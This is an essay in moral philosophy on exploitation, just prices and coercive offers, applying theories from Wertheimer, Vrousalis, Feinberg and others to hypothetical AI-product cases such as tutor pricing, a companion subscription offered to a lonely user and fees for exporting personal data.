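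Even this principle may not settle the price. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can trade with either of two buyers, one of whom values the good more. If the parties are patient, rational bargaining can lead to any price from half the higher value to all of it. This is a problem for Barry's defence, because an arbitrator can't copy the result of direct bargaining if there is no single result.

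A deeper objection is that Nash's solution starts from whatever bargaining positions the parties happen to have. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller must sell her phone because a burglar has emptied her hotel room. With more time she might get $1,000 for it, but she needs cash now and can find only one buyer. If he will pay at most $200 and she is desperate enough to accept as little as $100, Nash's solution is $150. It might be rational for both of them to agree on that price, but the buyer gets a bargain because she was robbed.

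The solution can also penalise a party for being poor. Suppose the student's satisfaction rises with the square root of her gain, so that the first few dollars matter most to her, while a dollar is always worth the same to the provider. With no rival available, the product is now largest at a price of $70, which is $15 more than before. She pays more because she is more anxious to get some deal. Poor people may really bargain this way, but their anxiety is an odd reason to call the result fair.

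### The price in a competitive market

By Wertheimer's own standard, the fair price is the one that informed buyers and sellers, under no special pressure, would reach in a competitive market, so it doesn't depend on haggling. Suppose a second rescuer, Ann, arrives in the snowstorm just as Jane is about to demand 100 denarii. If the two women don't collude, they will undercut each other until the price reaches 50. Jane can no longer profit from Joe having nobody else to turn to, so 50 is also the fair price when she is the only rescuer.

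Suppose instead that several providers offer equally good tutors that each cost $10 a month to supply. If one charges $90, another can win its customers by charging $80, and so on until the price is about $10. The student then keeps nearly the whole surplus. Wertheimer would accept this unequal division, because he claims only that neither side takes unfair advantage of the other at a competitive price, not that the price reflects what anyone deserves. His standard also yields a sensible price in the desert case, where competing sellers would charge roughly what it costs to bring a bottle there, however much the hiker values her life.

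Aquinas seems to have identified the just price with the usual market price, and John Locke did so explicitly. Locke thought a merchant could charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a near famine than in Ostend, as long as people could afford it, since the whole market in Dunkirk was short of corn. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100. On this view, a seller may raise a price because of general scarcity but not because one buyer is desperate. But most respondents in the snow shovel survey objected even to a price that rose for everyone.

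The philosopher Ruth Sample complains that Wertheimer never explains why a competitive price should count as fair. In countries where workers far outnumber employers, competition can drive wages very low. Jeremy Snyder adds that a wage may pass Wertheimer's test and still not cover a worker's basic needs. As Kuyumcuoğlu notes, Wertheimer can answer that some other wrong, such as colonialism or a corrupt government, explains why those workers are so poor. But people who object to sweatshops usually think the employer is doing something wrong too.

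Defenders of sweatshops can also argue that the wage in a competitive market must already be the fairest one available, because if an employer could pay its workers more and still profit, a competitor would lure them away with a better offer. Richard challenges this by imagining two factories. One is an ordinary firm. In the other, workers rent a place on the assembly line each day, bid for screws, buy half-finished goods from the worker before them and sell them on to the next. The second factory has far more competition, and by Wertheimer's standard its prices are fairer, but bidding wastes so much time that everyone in it is poorer.

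The imaginary market is also hard to specify. Kuyumcuoğlu describes a collector who needs one rare piece of porcelain to complete his set. A shopkeeper learns of this and raises the price. To find the competitive price, we would have to imagine many sellers of the same piece, but then the piece wouldn't be rare and the collector might not want it. Similarly, for an exceptionally good AI tutor, we can imagine rivals with the same technology, which would bring the price down to $10, or rivals with the inferior systems they actually have, which would allow a higher price.

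We also can't imagine away everything that strengthens one side's position. Someone who has forgotten her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and nobody thinks she has grounds to complain. Universities charge for knowledge their students lack. We need a view about which advantages are fair before we can decide which kinds of pressure and ignorance to remove from the imaginary market.

### Basic needs

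Sample and Snyder look instead at whether people gain enough. They think that when we deal with someone who lacks food, shelter or other necessities, respect for her value as a human being requires us to help her, and that an exploiter treats her need as a chance to make money. The standard example is an employer who could afford to pay a living wage but doesn't. For Snyder, the duty depends on how much the workers rely on that employer, and it doesn't require the employer to become poor.

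This standard may not apply to the tutor. If the student has a comfortable home and wants help with an evening class in Italian, she can pay $90, or even $99.99, and still meet all her basic needs. If she needs the tutor to qualify for any decent job and has to skip meals to pay for it, the price does seem wrong by this standard. But so might a price of $30, if she has only $20 left after paying for food and rent. The result depends on her budget, which the provider probably doesn't know, and on whether we count education as a basic need.

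The standard is even harder to apply when the person in need makes many small deals. Suppose a poor woman sells apples from a stall. No single customer can be responsible for supporting her for a year, or even for a day if she sells a lot. Each customer's share would depend on how many others come and how hard she works. And if people can count on better terms whenever they are in need, they may take bigger risks at other people's expense, which economists call moral hazard.

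Simpler cases also suggest that meeting basic needs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair deal. Two very poor people can trade fairly even if neither can meet the other's needs. A rich man can sell his yacht to another rich man at an unfairly low price, even though both can still meet their basic needs. It may be more plausible that an unfair price is worse when it leaves the buyer without necessities. That would explain why helping a student who skips meals seems more urgent than helping one who is learning Italian, even if the provider overcharges both by the same amount.

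### Freedom from prior injustice

Steiner judges the deal by how the student came to be in such a weak position. He holds that a deal is exploitative when an earlier injustice causes one party to gain more from it, and the other less, than they would have without that injustice.

Suppose the provider illegally drove out a rival whose competition would have kept the price at $40. Without that injustice, the student would have gained $60 a month and the provider $30, so by Steiner's test the provider exploits her. Someone else could also have committed the injustice. Perhaps her local government neglected the schools in her part of town, and she would need a private tutor less if it had treated the town's schools equally. But if she has no alternative simply because nobody else has built a tutor in her language, the provider doesn't exploit her on Steiner's account, even at a price of $99.99.

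The economist John Roemer applies a similar idea to whole societies. On his account, the rest of society exploits a group if it dominates the group, and if the group's withdrawal with a certain share of the assets would leave the group better off and everyone else worse off. The kind of exploitation depends on which share the test uses. Medieval serfs would have gained by leaving with just their own land and labour, which makes their exploitation feudal. Workers under capitalism might gain by leaving with an equal share of all transferable property. People can accept the structure of Roemer's test and still disagree about which share a group ought to have.

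Students would probably be better off if they could withdraw with an equal share of the provider's software and data centres. But that supports a charge of exploitation only if we already think everyone should own those assets equally. Roemer's test also suits a complaint by users as a group better than one subscriber's complaint about her bill.

Without the requirement of domination, Roemer's test can give strange results. Jon Elster imagines two groups with equal assets that never trade. One works hard, only because its members enjoy looking down on their idle neighbours. The idlers avoid work because they wrongly blame it for the other group's grim way of life. On their own, the idlers would do better and the hard workers would do worse, so the test would count the hard workers as exploiting people they have no dealings with. But Will Kymlicka objects that domination has nothing to do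 with the unequal ownership that Roemer thought was the real problem, and Roemer admitted that he had no clear account of domination.

Other critics deny that exploitation needs any earlier injustice. Zwolinski imagines a traveller stranded in the desert by her own poor planning. A rescuer who demands everything she owns seems to exploit her, although no injustice left her stranded. Zwolinski adds that profiting from an injustice isn't always exploitation. If an arsonist burns down someone's house, a builder can charge the normal price to rebuild it without exploiting the owner.

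Steiner could say that the builder gains nothing extra from the fire if he would otherwise have had similar work elsewhere. The traveller is a harder case. One reply is that justice requires us to rescue people whatever the cause of their trouble, so the rescuer commits an injustice by threatening to leave her. Another is that the rescuer doesn't exploit her, because people who cause their own problems should not expect others to bear the burden. A compromise would let him charge her more than he would charge an innocent victim, up to some limit. This is probably closest to what most people would say, but the limit has to come from another standard of fairness.

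### Software that is expensive to build and cheap to supply

The $10 in the example covers only the cost of supplying one more student. Suppose the tutor also cost $96 million to develop and will be out of date in two years, which works out to $4 million a month. If competition held the price at $10, the provider would recover none of the development cost, and a company that expected that price would not build the tutor.

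Equal shares and Nash's solution have a milder version of the same problem. Once the tutor exists, the provider has spent the development money whether or not this student subscribes, so $10 is still the least it would accept from her and $55 is still the fair price. With 50,000 subscribers like her, a price of $55 would bring in $2.25 million a month above running costs, but the provider would still lose $1.75 million after development costs. If the students and the provider instead agreed on a price before the provider built the tutor, development would count as a cost and the fair price would be higher. The table assumes that every subscriber values the tutor at $100.

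| Subscribers | Development cost for each, per month | Price that just covers all costs | Equal-shares price with development counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $80 | $90 | $95 |
| 100,000 | $40 | $50 | $75 |
| 200,000 | $20 | $30 | $65 |
| 400,000 | $10 | $20 | $60 |

Reiff defends the view in the third column. He argues that a just price equals the average total cost of making the product, including costs that fall on outsiders, such as pollution. In his view, people care about market prices mainly as a sign of what things cost to produce. They expect a big store to charge less than a corner shop because its costs are lower, but they don't think a small dairy farmer acts unjustly by charging more than giant producers do.

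Many economists once favored charging buyers only the cost of producing one more unit and covering the rest from taxes. A government could pay the $4 million a month and let every student have the tutor for $10. Reiff objects that people who never use a product would then pay for those who do, and that richer people would benefit most because they consume more. This objection seems weaker for a tutor, since governments already pay for schools in much the same way. A provider could also recover its costs by charging more to customers who want the product more, but Reiff thinks this overcharges some buyers and undercharges others.

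A price based on average cost needs to allow for risk. If only one in three attempts to build a tutor succeeds, a company may need to recover the cost of all three from the one that works. With 400,000 subscribers, the price needed to cover its costs would rise from $20 to $40. Reiff leaves room for a reasonable profit above the just price, so he doesn't treat every higher price as exploitation. Waste is a harder problem, because a company that spent twice as much as it needed to could justify a higher price than a careful one. Reiff accepts this for a slow house painter, whose customers can hire someone faster, but the student has no other tutor to switch to.

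Wertheimer's standard can help here if we take the competitive price to be the one at which an efficient newcomer could just cover all its costs. We then have to decide how many companies to imagine. A single company serving 400,000 students can cover its costs by charging $20. Four companies with 100,000 students each would have to charge $50, and ten with 40,000 each would have to charge $110, which is more than the tutor is worth to anyone. As in Richard's second factory, enough competition would leave everyone worse off.

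High development costs also explain why a provider may have no rivals. Richard describes a remote village where a single mining company pays barely enough for its workers to live on, although it could easily pay more. Steiner can say that the low wages depend on an injustice if the company keeps competitors away with armed guards or friends in government, but not if they stay away only because opening a mine there is expensive. The same goes for a provider that has no rivals because tutors are expensive to build. This distinction is hard to accept, since the villagers are equally poor and stuck in both cases.

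For software, average cost with an allowance for risk seems the most workable of these standards. A price set this way covers the cost of the product and doesn't rise because the student needs it more. But the standard depends on facts about the provider's costs and customers that she is unlikely to know. This helps explain why Ferguson thinks unfair prices may be everywhere without anyone being able to tell who is gaining too much. For example, at a price of $90 a month, the provider makes $70 a month from each subscriber after all its costs if it has 400,000 of them. If it has 50,000, it only breaks even, and the student's $10 is the whole gain.

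## The case that the wrong is disrespect or domination

A buyer can pay a fair price and still feel that the seller used her. Some philosophers think she may be right. They hold that exploitation is wrong because of how one party treats the other's weakness, regardless of how the two divide the gains.

To compare these accounts, suppose a woman has moved to a new city and uses an AI assistant for recipes and work emails. She often writes late at night and sometimes mentions that she ate alone again. The assistant infers that she is lonely and offers her a companion feature for $8 a month that chats with her in the evenings and remembers what she tells it. It truthfully explains why it is making the offer. She subscribes and likes it.

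The feature is worth $20 a month to her and costs the provider $6, including a share of the development costs. She gains $12 and the provider gains $2. An equal split of the gains would have put the price at $13. Rival companions cost about the same, she can easily afford the fee, and her loneliness isn't the result of injustice, so if the provider has wronged her, it isn't because of the price.

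### Making money from a weakness

Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, argues that to exploit a person is to use her or her abilities by taking advantage of a vulnerability. We think it shameful to do this and degrading to have it done to us. Vrousalis (2019), in *How exploiters dominate*, states the account this way: one person exploits another if and only if he treats her vulnerabilities as opportunities to advance his own interests.

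The provider seems to meet this condition. It noticed that the woman was lonely and made a sale, where a friend might have invited her to dinner. Since the condition doesn't depend on price, the verdict would be the same at $1 a month. It would change if the provider had nothing to gain, for example if a charity ran the assistant and supplied the companion at cost. It might also change if every user saw the feature on the same menu and she picked it herself. The provider would still be making money from lonely people in general, but it would not have used what it knew about her.

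But much honest work also meets this condition. Richard Arneson, who thinks exploitation is always a matter of unfairness, imagines the only surgeon in a remote region. She finds a cancer that will soon kill her patient unless she operates. He would give her everything he owns, but she charges a modest price, "better than fair", and makes a good living from patients like him. She treats his illness as an opportunity to advance her interests, yet it is hard to believe she wrongs him. Richard Miller raises the same objection, using oncologists and personal trainers as examples.

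Wood has a partial answer, because he uses "exploitation" more broadly than most of his critics. He denies that exploitation is wrong by definition, and he thinks a fundamentally just society could still be full of it. So he could say that the surgeon exploits her patient's illness innocently. But then we can't use the condition to tell whether the provider has done anything wrong. We would still need to know when making use of a weakness degrades the person who has it.

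### A duty to protect the vulnerable

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Goodin thinks people exploit others when they play for advantage in a situation that makes this inappropriate, and that doing so violates a duty to protect the vulnerable. The duty applies whatever made someone vulnerable, whereas Steiner requires an earlier injustice. For Goodin, it makes no difference whether the woman's employer forced her to move or she lost touch with her friends through her own neglect.

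Goodin also specifies when one person is open to exploitation by another. Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, reads him as requiring three conditions.

1. She lacks something that she needs in order to flourish.
2. She can get it only from the other party.
3. The other party is free to withhold it.

A lonely woman can meet the first condition even with a good salary, because most people need company to live well. The third condition holds because the provider can refuse to supply the feature. The second doesn't hold on the evening she subscribes, since she could choose a rival companion or join a choir.

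The charge may hold six months later. By then she has told the companion about her sister's illness and her job interviews, and she would have to start again with any rival. If the provider now doubles the fee because it can tell that she won't leave, it is playing for advantage against someone who depends on it. She would be less dependent if the provider had let her take her conversations to a competitor.

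The duty to protect her could also affect the original offer. Suppose the assistant has good reason to think a free walking group nearby would help her more than the companion would. A provider with that duty should probably have the assistant mention the group. If the provider suppresses the suggestion to earn $2 a month, it fails in its duty, even though the price is fair and she is glad to have the companion. If the assistant mentions the group and she still prefers the companion, Goodin would probably ask nothing more of the provider.

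Vrousalis objects that the wrong can't simply be a failure to protect, because someone can protect a person by exploiting him. For example, a factory owner might be able to keep a man safe from a killer only by hiring him on a sweatshop contract. Goodin could reply that the duty to protect also forbids the owner to press his advantage while he is helping. That seems right, but we still need either a standard of fairness or a clearer idea of disrespect to tell which terms count as pressing an advantage.

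### Domination for self-enrichment

Vrousalis explains the wrong more clearly by defining exploitation as "domination for self-enrichment". A *dominates* B when A has power over B, is disposed to use it, and gets B to treat that power as her reason for doing what A wants. A exploits B when B's act also enriches A.

Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation: A Primer*, distinguishes two ways of using power to explain why a surgeon who profits from illness need not be exploiting anyone. When a highwayman points a gun at a rambler, her only reason to hand over her money is his power to shoot her. Teachers and doctors have power too, but when things go well they help people act for other reasons. A student reads a book because it is worth reading, and a patient takes a medicine because it will make him better.

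The account doesn't require the victim to be in need. In another of Vrousalis's examples, one billionaire knows an embarrassing secret about a second and is morally free to reveal it or keep it. The first offers to keep quiet if the second mows his lawn for a year. Neither man is in need, but the second man's only reason to mow the lawn is the first man's power to embarrass him. Vrousalis counts this as exploitation, though a much less urgent case than that of badly paid factory workers.

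The lonely woman subscribes because she enjoys having someone to talk to in the evening. She would have that reason whatever power the provider had over her, so as described the provider probably doesn't dominate her. But suppose the assistant had chatted warmly with her for free for months, then one evening turned curt and told her that friendly conversation now costs $8 a month. The price is the same, and we can assume her gain is too, but this looks much more like domination because she is paying the provider to restore something it took away to make her pay.

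In his 2013 paper, Vrousalis defined domination differently, as taking advantage of one's power over someone in a way that is disrespectful to her. He also suggested testing for respect by asking whether each side could state its reasons openly without having cause to feel shame or guilt. The provider could tell the woman, "We thought you might like some company, and this is what it costs," but it could hardly tell her, "We waited for a night when you sounded miserable, because people are more likely to buy then." On this definition, the timing of the offer can determine whether the provider exploits her, even if she would have bought the companion on any other night.

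For economic relationships, Vrousalis adds the condition that the exploiter receives more labour than he gives and the victim receives less. This has an odd result when an offer is very generous. A billionaire offers a person on an average wage $1 million for sex, and the person accepts. At about $70 for an hour of average labour, the billionaire has given some 14,000 hours' worth and received perhaps eight. Vrousalis says that the billionaire dominates the other person but might not exploit them, unless he got the money by exploiting somebody else.

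By the same arithmetic, what the woman pays for the companion each month is equivalent to about seven minutes of average labour. If the provider spends five minutes' labour on her, it can exploit her, but if it spends eight, it can't, however badly it treats her. It seems strange for her complaint to depend on that difference. Vrousalis allows for a more general definition that drops the labour requirement and covers people who sell a kidney or their blood. That definition suits software users better.

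A more serious difficulty is that every seller has some power over the buyer. The woman talks to the companion because she enjoys it, but she pays the $8 because the provider will cut her off if she doesn't. If that were enough for domination, nearly every purchase would involve it. Vrousalis accepts a similar conclusion about jobs, arguing that workers under capitalism must choose between dominated work and no work, because they act on their employers' power to pay them or fire them. If we said the same about shopping, the charge against the provider would apply equally to a greengrocer. Vrousalis can avoid this by requiring that a dominator also subordinate the other person or treat her as a servant, but he admits that these notions are vague.

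### Unfair or degrading

Daniel Susser, who writes about the ethics of digital technology, thinks both unfairness and disrespect can make exploitation wrong. He borrows Zwolinski's definition of wrongful exploitation as taking advantage of someone in an unfair or degrading way. Either fault is enough, and many exchanges have both. Susser thinks a sweatshop owner who could pay his workers more and doesn't is treating them unfairly. A hiker who pays $1,000 for water in the desert keeps almost all of the gains from the exchange, so Susser explains the wrong in that case as degradation.

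The second example supports his definition less than he suggests, because $1,000 is still far above the competitive price of the water. Someone who thinks all exploitation is unfair can therefore condemn the seller without mentioning degradation. To show that degradation matters in its own right, we need a case whose terms are fair by any reasonable standard, such as the companion at $8.

Susser concludes from this definition that digital platforms can wrong people who consent to an exchange and benefit from it. Technology companies often answer critics by saying that users choose these services and gain from them. Susser replies that giving people another option can still be wrong if they accept it only because they lack decent alternatives and the terms are unfair or degrading. He makes this charge against gig work and some forms of pricing and advertising, but he thinks we have to check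 in each case whether people are vulnerable and what alternatives they have.

He also argues that platforms can find and use weaknesses that sellers could not have used before. A shopkeeper might guess that a regular customer is lonely, but an assistant that reads months of someone's messages has far better evidence, and its provider can apply the same method to millions of people.

Even so, the woman in the example isn't an easy case for Susser. She has decent alternatives, and a profit of $2 leaves little room for better terms. The charge would be stronger if she were housebound and the companion were the only one available in her language. Even then the price would be fair, so the complaint would have to be that the offer degrades her. Susser takes his idea of degradation largely from Wood, so he also needs to explain why the surgeon's patient has no such complaint.

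### The hungry customer

Arneson thinks it is a mistake to look for a wrong other than unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his objection with a man who sells sandwiches. A hungry customer is vulnerable to him because he controls something she wants and would benefit from. He profits from her hunger, but if he charges an ordinary price, it is hard to see how he wrongs her. We would start to object if the price were unfair, perhaps because he was the only seller or because an injustice had left her without food. The entry concludes that unfairness seems to be necessary for exploitation.

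Some accounts explain disrespect in terms of more specific wrongs. Jonathan Wolff says that exploiters fail to acknowledge another person's standing as an end in herself, which he explains in Kantian terms as using her circumstances to get her to comply with something unfair. For Sample, disrespect amounts to ignoring people's basic needs or profiting from past injustice.

The best reply is that the sandwich case shows only that profiting from a weakness isn't enough to make a sale wrong. That is a problem for Wood's condition if we treat it as a test of wrongdoing, but it doesn't show that every wrongful sale is unfair. A defender of the domination account can agree that the seller does nothing wrong, because the customer buys the sandwich to eat it and the seller doesn't treat her as his servant. Vrousalis, in *Exploitation as Domination* (2016), insists for this reason that his view is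 distinct from Wood's.

To complete the reply, Vrousalis needs a case of exploitation without unfairness. He uses one of Arneson's examples, in which Ant has worked all summer while Grasshopper lazed about. In January, Ant sells Grasshopper food at a very high price. The sale raises Grasshopper's welfare from two to three and Ant's from three to twelve. Arneson gives priority to people who are badly off through no fault of their own, and by that standard Ant still has less than he deserves compared with Grasshopper. Arneson therefore sees nothing wrong with the sale, but Vrousalis thinks Ant is preying on someone he could have helped without losing anything himself.

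Most people would probably side with Vrousalis about Ant, but the example counts only against Arneson's own standard of fairness. A very high price for food that Ant could give up without loss would fail Wertheimer's market test. So would the terms in Vrousalis's main example, in which someone pulls a stranger out of a pit on condition that she works for him for $2 a day for the rest of her life. In both cases the terms are so bad that we can't tell whether the power or the price makes the exchange wrong.

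A variation on the sandwich case separates them better. A seller charges the ordinary price but makes the hungry customer beg first, because he enjoys watching her do it. She leaves better off than if she had gone hungry, yet he has used her hunger to humiliate her.

Arneson could answer that the begging counts as a burden on her, so the terms are unfair after all. But if "unfair" covers humiliation as well as money, he has conceded most of what his opponents wanted, and the disagreement would be largely about words. Vrousalis complains that Arneson's view trivialises exploitation by making it depend entirely on unfairness, and he prefers to keep the two separate. Suppose a woman fleeing persecution hides in a man's boat while he rows across a river. She may be taking unfair advantage of his effort, but she has no power over him, and Vrousalis doesn't think she exploits him.

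The provider hasn't made the lonely woman beg, but its offer still differs from the sandwich seller's in how it learned of her need. The hungry customer asks for food, whereas the woman was asking about recipes and the provider used what she let slip to sell her something else. If she had told the assistant that she was lonely and asked what might help, an honest offer at $8 would be much like selling her a sandwich.

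If she hadn't asked, she might reasonably feel that the provider had abused her confidence. This may be a complaint about privacy more than about exploitation. We can test this by imagining that the assistant had drawn the same inference but used it only to tell her about the walking group. If she would mind that just as much, she objects to the inference itself. If she would mind it much less, part of her complaint is that the provider made money from the inference, and a lower price would not entirely remove that complaint.

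## When pressure or temptation spoils consent

On Ferguson's view, an unfair deal wrongs a user only if her consent to it is invalid, so her complaint depends on how the provider got her to agree. His critics also need to know which agreements are valid. Everyone accepts that a man who hands his wallet to a gunman keeps his right to it. An AI provider can use milder methods, such as withholding something a user needs until she pays or running a companion that begs her not to log off, and she may still end up better off than if she had never dealt with the provider.

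### The price of a rescue

A passer-by in a boat offers to save a drowning man for $10,000, and the man accepts. Robert Nozick used this case to ask what separates a threat from an offer, and Wertheimer used it to explain how a proposal can seem to be both.

The proposal is an offer by the no-deal baseline, because it leaves the man far better off than if the passer-by had rowed on. But someone who can easily save a drowning man has a duty to do it for free. The man's *moral baseline* is how he would fare if the other party did everything it owes him, which here means a free rescue. The deal leaves him $10,000 worse off than that. A *coercive offer* is a proposal that, like this one, leaves a person better off than no deal but worse off than their moral baseline.

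His complaint is that the passer-by may not charge at all, so even a small fee would be too much. Jane, by contrast, could fairly charge 50 denarii for her trouble when she towed Joe's car out of the snow.

*Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a course handout on Wertheimer's theory, gives three ways of choosing a baseline. We can ask what would normally happen without the proposal, what the proposer owes, or how the proposal feels to the recipient. The passer-by makes an offer by the first test, because the man would otherwise drown, but a threat by the second, because he proposes to withhold a rescue that the man has a right to.

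What normally happens can be a poor guide to whether a proposal is a threat. In another of Nozick's cases, described in the handout *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a slave owner beats a slave every morning. One day he promises not to if the slave does a task for him. The slave would be better off than on an ordinary morning. But the owner has no right to beat him, however regularly he does it, so by common sense this should count as a threat.

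Wertheimer thinks the right test depends on why we are asking. Pressure that makes a confession worthless as evidence, for example, may be too weak to excuse a crime. To judge whether consent is valid, he and Franklin Miller use the moral test. They argue that coercion invalidates a person's consent only if the proposer threatens to violate her rights or to fail in a duty to her, and she has no reasonable alternative to accepting. Millum and Garnett (2019), in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, accept this account and illustrate it with a patient who has appendicitis. The patient may be in as much danger as the swimmer, but a surgeon who charges for the operation doesn't coerce him unless the patient has a right to it for free.

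### Forty dollars for three years of records

Suppose a woman who gets migraines has spent three years telling an AI assistant what she ate, how she slept and when the headaches came. She wants to move to a rival service and take her records with her. The provider charges $40 to export them, though doing so costs it almost nothing. The records are worth $200 to her, because without them she would have to start again.

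| What happens | Her gain |
|---|---|
| She leaves without her records | $0 |
| She pays $40 for them | $160 |
| She gets them free | $200 |

If she has a right to a free export, she is in the same position as the swimmer, with less at stake. The deal leaves her $160 better off than no deal but $40 worse off than if the provider gave her the free export it owes her, so it is a coercive offer. If she has no such right, the provider is selling her a service. She might still think $40 is an unfair price for something so cheap to supply, but that would be a complaint about the terms rather than about coercion.

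A provider that tells a customer in Lyon to pay $40 or lose her records is probably threatening to withhold data she has a legal right to. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company under a contract or by consent, and the company normally has to supply it free. Three years of diary entries seem a clear example of such data.

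Where no such law applies, we have to ask what the provider owes her on other grounds. If it promised free exports when she signed up, she has a claim to them. If it announced the $40 fee at the start and charged a lower subscription because of it, her claim looks weak. She could argue that the records are hers because she wrote them and the provider only stored them. But people who put furniture in storage expect to pay to get it out, and they don't consider the fee a ransom.

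Wertheimer's tests can also disagree about a change of policy. Suppose exports were free until last month. The new fee makes her worse off than she could normally have expected to be, and it probably feels to her like a threat, but by the moral test it is a threat only if she had a right to free exports. Conversely, a provider that has charged European customers $40 for years can't defend the fee by pointing out that it is usual, any more than the slave owner can defend his conduct that way.

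The second condition, that she has no reasonable alternative, is more problematic. Suppose she has a right to free export but could also copy the entries out by hand over a weekend. If she pays the $40 to save herself the work, then on Wertheimer and Miller's account coercion hasn't invalidated her consent. Yet it is hard to believe she has given up her claim to the money. Like the creditor in Faraci's example, who accepts $50 of the $100 somebody owes him, she has settled for part of what was already hers. The condition makes sense as a test of whether she had to give in, but less sense as a test of whether the provider may keep the $40.

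### When the proposer owes nothing

Many people who take advantage of someone's need have no duty to relieve it. In Feinberg's main example, a woman's child will die without expensive surgery, and a millionaire offers to pay for it if she becomes his mistress for six months. If he has no duty to pay, this is a genuine offer under the moral test.

Feinberg still calls it a coercive offer. It makes the woman freer in one way, because it gives her an option she didn't have before, but the only outcome she can bear is now the one the millionaire has chosen for her. Feinberg uses the term more broadly than Wertheimer does, because for Feinberg an offer can be coercive even when it gives the recipient no less than the person making it owes them.

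Feinberg thinks voluntariness comes in degrees, and that how much of it valid consent requires depends on what the consent is for. In his view, the woman's agreement is voluntary enough to clear the millionaire of rape but not to bind her to the contract, so the millionaire can't sue her if she leaves after a month. The first half of that verdict now looks dated, as noted in the handout on Feinberg, but the general idea is useful. Suppose our migraine sufferer could recover her records only by signing up for another two years. Feinberg could say that the provider may keep the fees for the months she used but can't hold her to the rest.

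The handout on Wertheimer treats his disagreement with Feinberg as largely about words. That seems right about the millionaire, whose conduct both can condemn. The disagreement matters more for software, where a user may badly need something that nobody owes her. Feinberg's measure of coercive pressure shows why need alone can't settle whether consent is valid. He subtracts the cost of meeting a demand from the cost of refusing it. For the woman with the records, that is $200 minus $40, or $160, which is also what she gains from the deal. At a price of $1, the pressure would rise to $199. If such pressure were enough to spoil consent, a lower price would make her consent more doubtful.

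Millum and Garnett agree that need doesn't invalidate consent, but they think it can still involve a kind of coercion. They imagine a drug company testing a blood pressure medicine in a country where most people near the trial live on less than a dollar a day. The company offers about $100 to anyone who completes the study, and an ethics committee objects that such a large payment is coercive. On Wertheimer and Miller's account, the committee is wrong because the company owes these people nothing and threatens none of their rights. Millum and Garnett reply that "coercion" covers two things. One is *consent-undermining coercion*, which Wertheimer and Miller describe correctly. The other is *coercion as subjection*, which leaves consent valid but is bad for the person who suffers it. Coercion as subjection has three conditions.

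1. She acts because it is her only way to avoid something she finds unacceptably bad.
2. The other party got her to act by helping to make this her only way out.
3. The other party's motives are not all ones that also move her.

The third condition excludes charity. Someone who accepts a gift because she is desperate does what the giver wants, but both of them want her to be less poor. The first condition excludes most ordinary temptation. A medical centre that pays students $5,000 to catch influenza and spend up to ten days on a ward may get volunteers who would never have come for less. But most of them could tolerate the alternative, such as a bigger student loan.

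An AI service can meet all three conditions. Suppose a man has lost his voice to illness and speaks to his children through a system that reproduces it. Only one provider offers this in his language, and it requires him to appear in its advertisements, which he hates doing. He agrees because he can't bear the alternative. On this account, his consent is valid and he is better off overall, but he still suffers a loss because he has to serve somebody else's purpose to keep his voice.

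The same would be true, to some degree, if the provider just asked for money. He wants to speak and the provider wants to be paid, so their motives differ. The account also covers an ordinary surgeon with a dying patient. Millum and Garnett accept this, and they don't think subjection by itself makes an act wrong. They describe a study that offers uninsured people with HIV free treatment in exchange for their medical data, and they think the researchers deserve praise even though some patients have no other way to stay alive.

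Their most practical conclusion is that cutting the payment, as the committee wanted, wouldn't make a person less subject to someone else's will. She is subject to it because her alternatives are bad, and paying her less doesn't improve them. Paying her more at least compensates her. Similarly, if the provider paid the man well for the advertisements, he would be just as dependent on it but would have less to regret.

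Kiener (2019), in *Consent, Threats, and Offers*, argues that an offer can invalidate consent. In his example, the police are about to investigate Peter for a drug crime. A medical researcher can destroy a crucial piece of evidence and offers to do so if Peter joins his clinical trial. The researcher didn't start the investigation and has every right to do nothing, so his offer isn't a threat. Kiener still thinks Peter's consent is invalid, because the researcher is abusing his power and has no good reason to make his help depend on Peter joining the trial.

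The example is persuasive partly because destroying evidence is a crime. If the researcher had offered to pay for a good lawyer, it would be much less clear that Peter's consent was void. But Kiener's point about the link still holds. A fee for exporting records at least pays for the export, while a provider that released them only in return for a five-star review would be using its hold over the user to get something unrelated to the export.

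Other philosophers think we can protect people in a weak position without denying that they consent. In *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, Valdman argues that we have a duty not to extract excessive benefits from people who can't reasonably refuse our offers. On this view, the man who lost his voice may validly consent, but his dependence still limits what the provider may ask of him. We would then need a standard for what counts as excessive, which brings back the dispute about how to divide the gains.

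### Good offers and bad judgement

People accept a *seductive offer* because it is attractive, not because of a threat. Feinberg puts enticement, such as a job offer in Houston, at the fully voluntary end of his scale. But in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes exploitation as profiting from some characteristic of another person, and says it can happen even if she consents fully voluntarily. John Lawrence Hill takes the narrower view that an offer is exploitative only if it creates or uses a psychological weakness that disturbs a person's ability to reason.

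An offer can be hard to refuse simply because it is good. If the translator's provider cut its price from $90 to $5, she would be foolish to say no. Wertheimer and Miller reserve *undue inducement* for an offer that "predictably triggers irrational decision-making", judged by the person's own settled aims. Ambuehl adds that a person with clear judgement would have refused such an offer (*An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, 2024).

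If we accept that addition, most undue inducements fall outside the subject of mutually beneficial exploitation, because a person who would refuse a deal if she thought clearly will usually do better without it. But an offer can also distort a choice between two good deals. Suppose a student needs an AI tutor for seven months, which is worth $700 to her, and she could pay $60 a month. Late one night the provider shows her an annual plan for $600 with a ten-minute countdown, and she panics and buys it. She ends up $100 better off than with no tutor, but paying monthly would have cost her $420 and left her $280 better off. She has a complaint about how the provider got her to choose, even though she gained from the deal.

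Many countries limit what people can earn from selling their eggs or joining clinical trials, partly because lawmakers fear that large sums will make them overlook the risks. Ambuehl's experiments are among the few direct tests of whether large incentives cloud people's judgement. An earlier version of this work appeared as *An Offer You Can't Refuse?* (2017), a working paper from CESifo, a research network in Munich.

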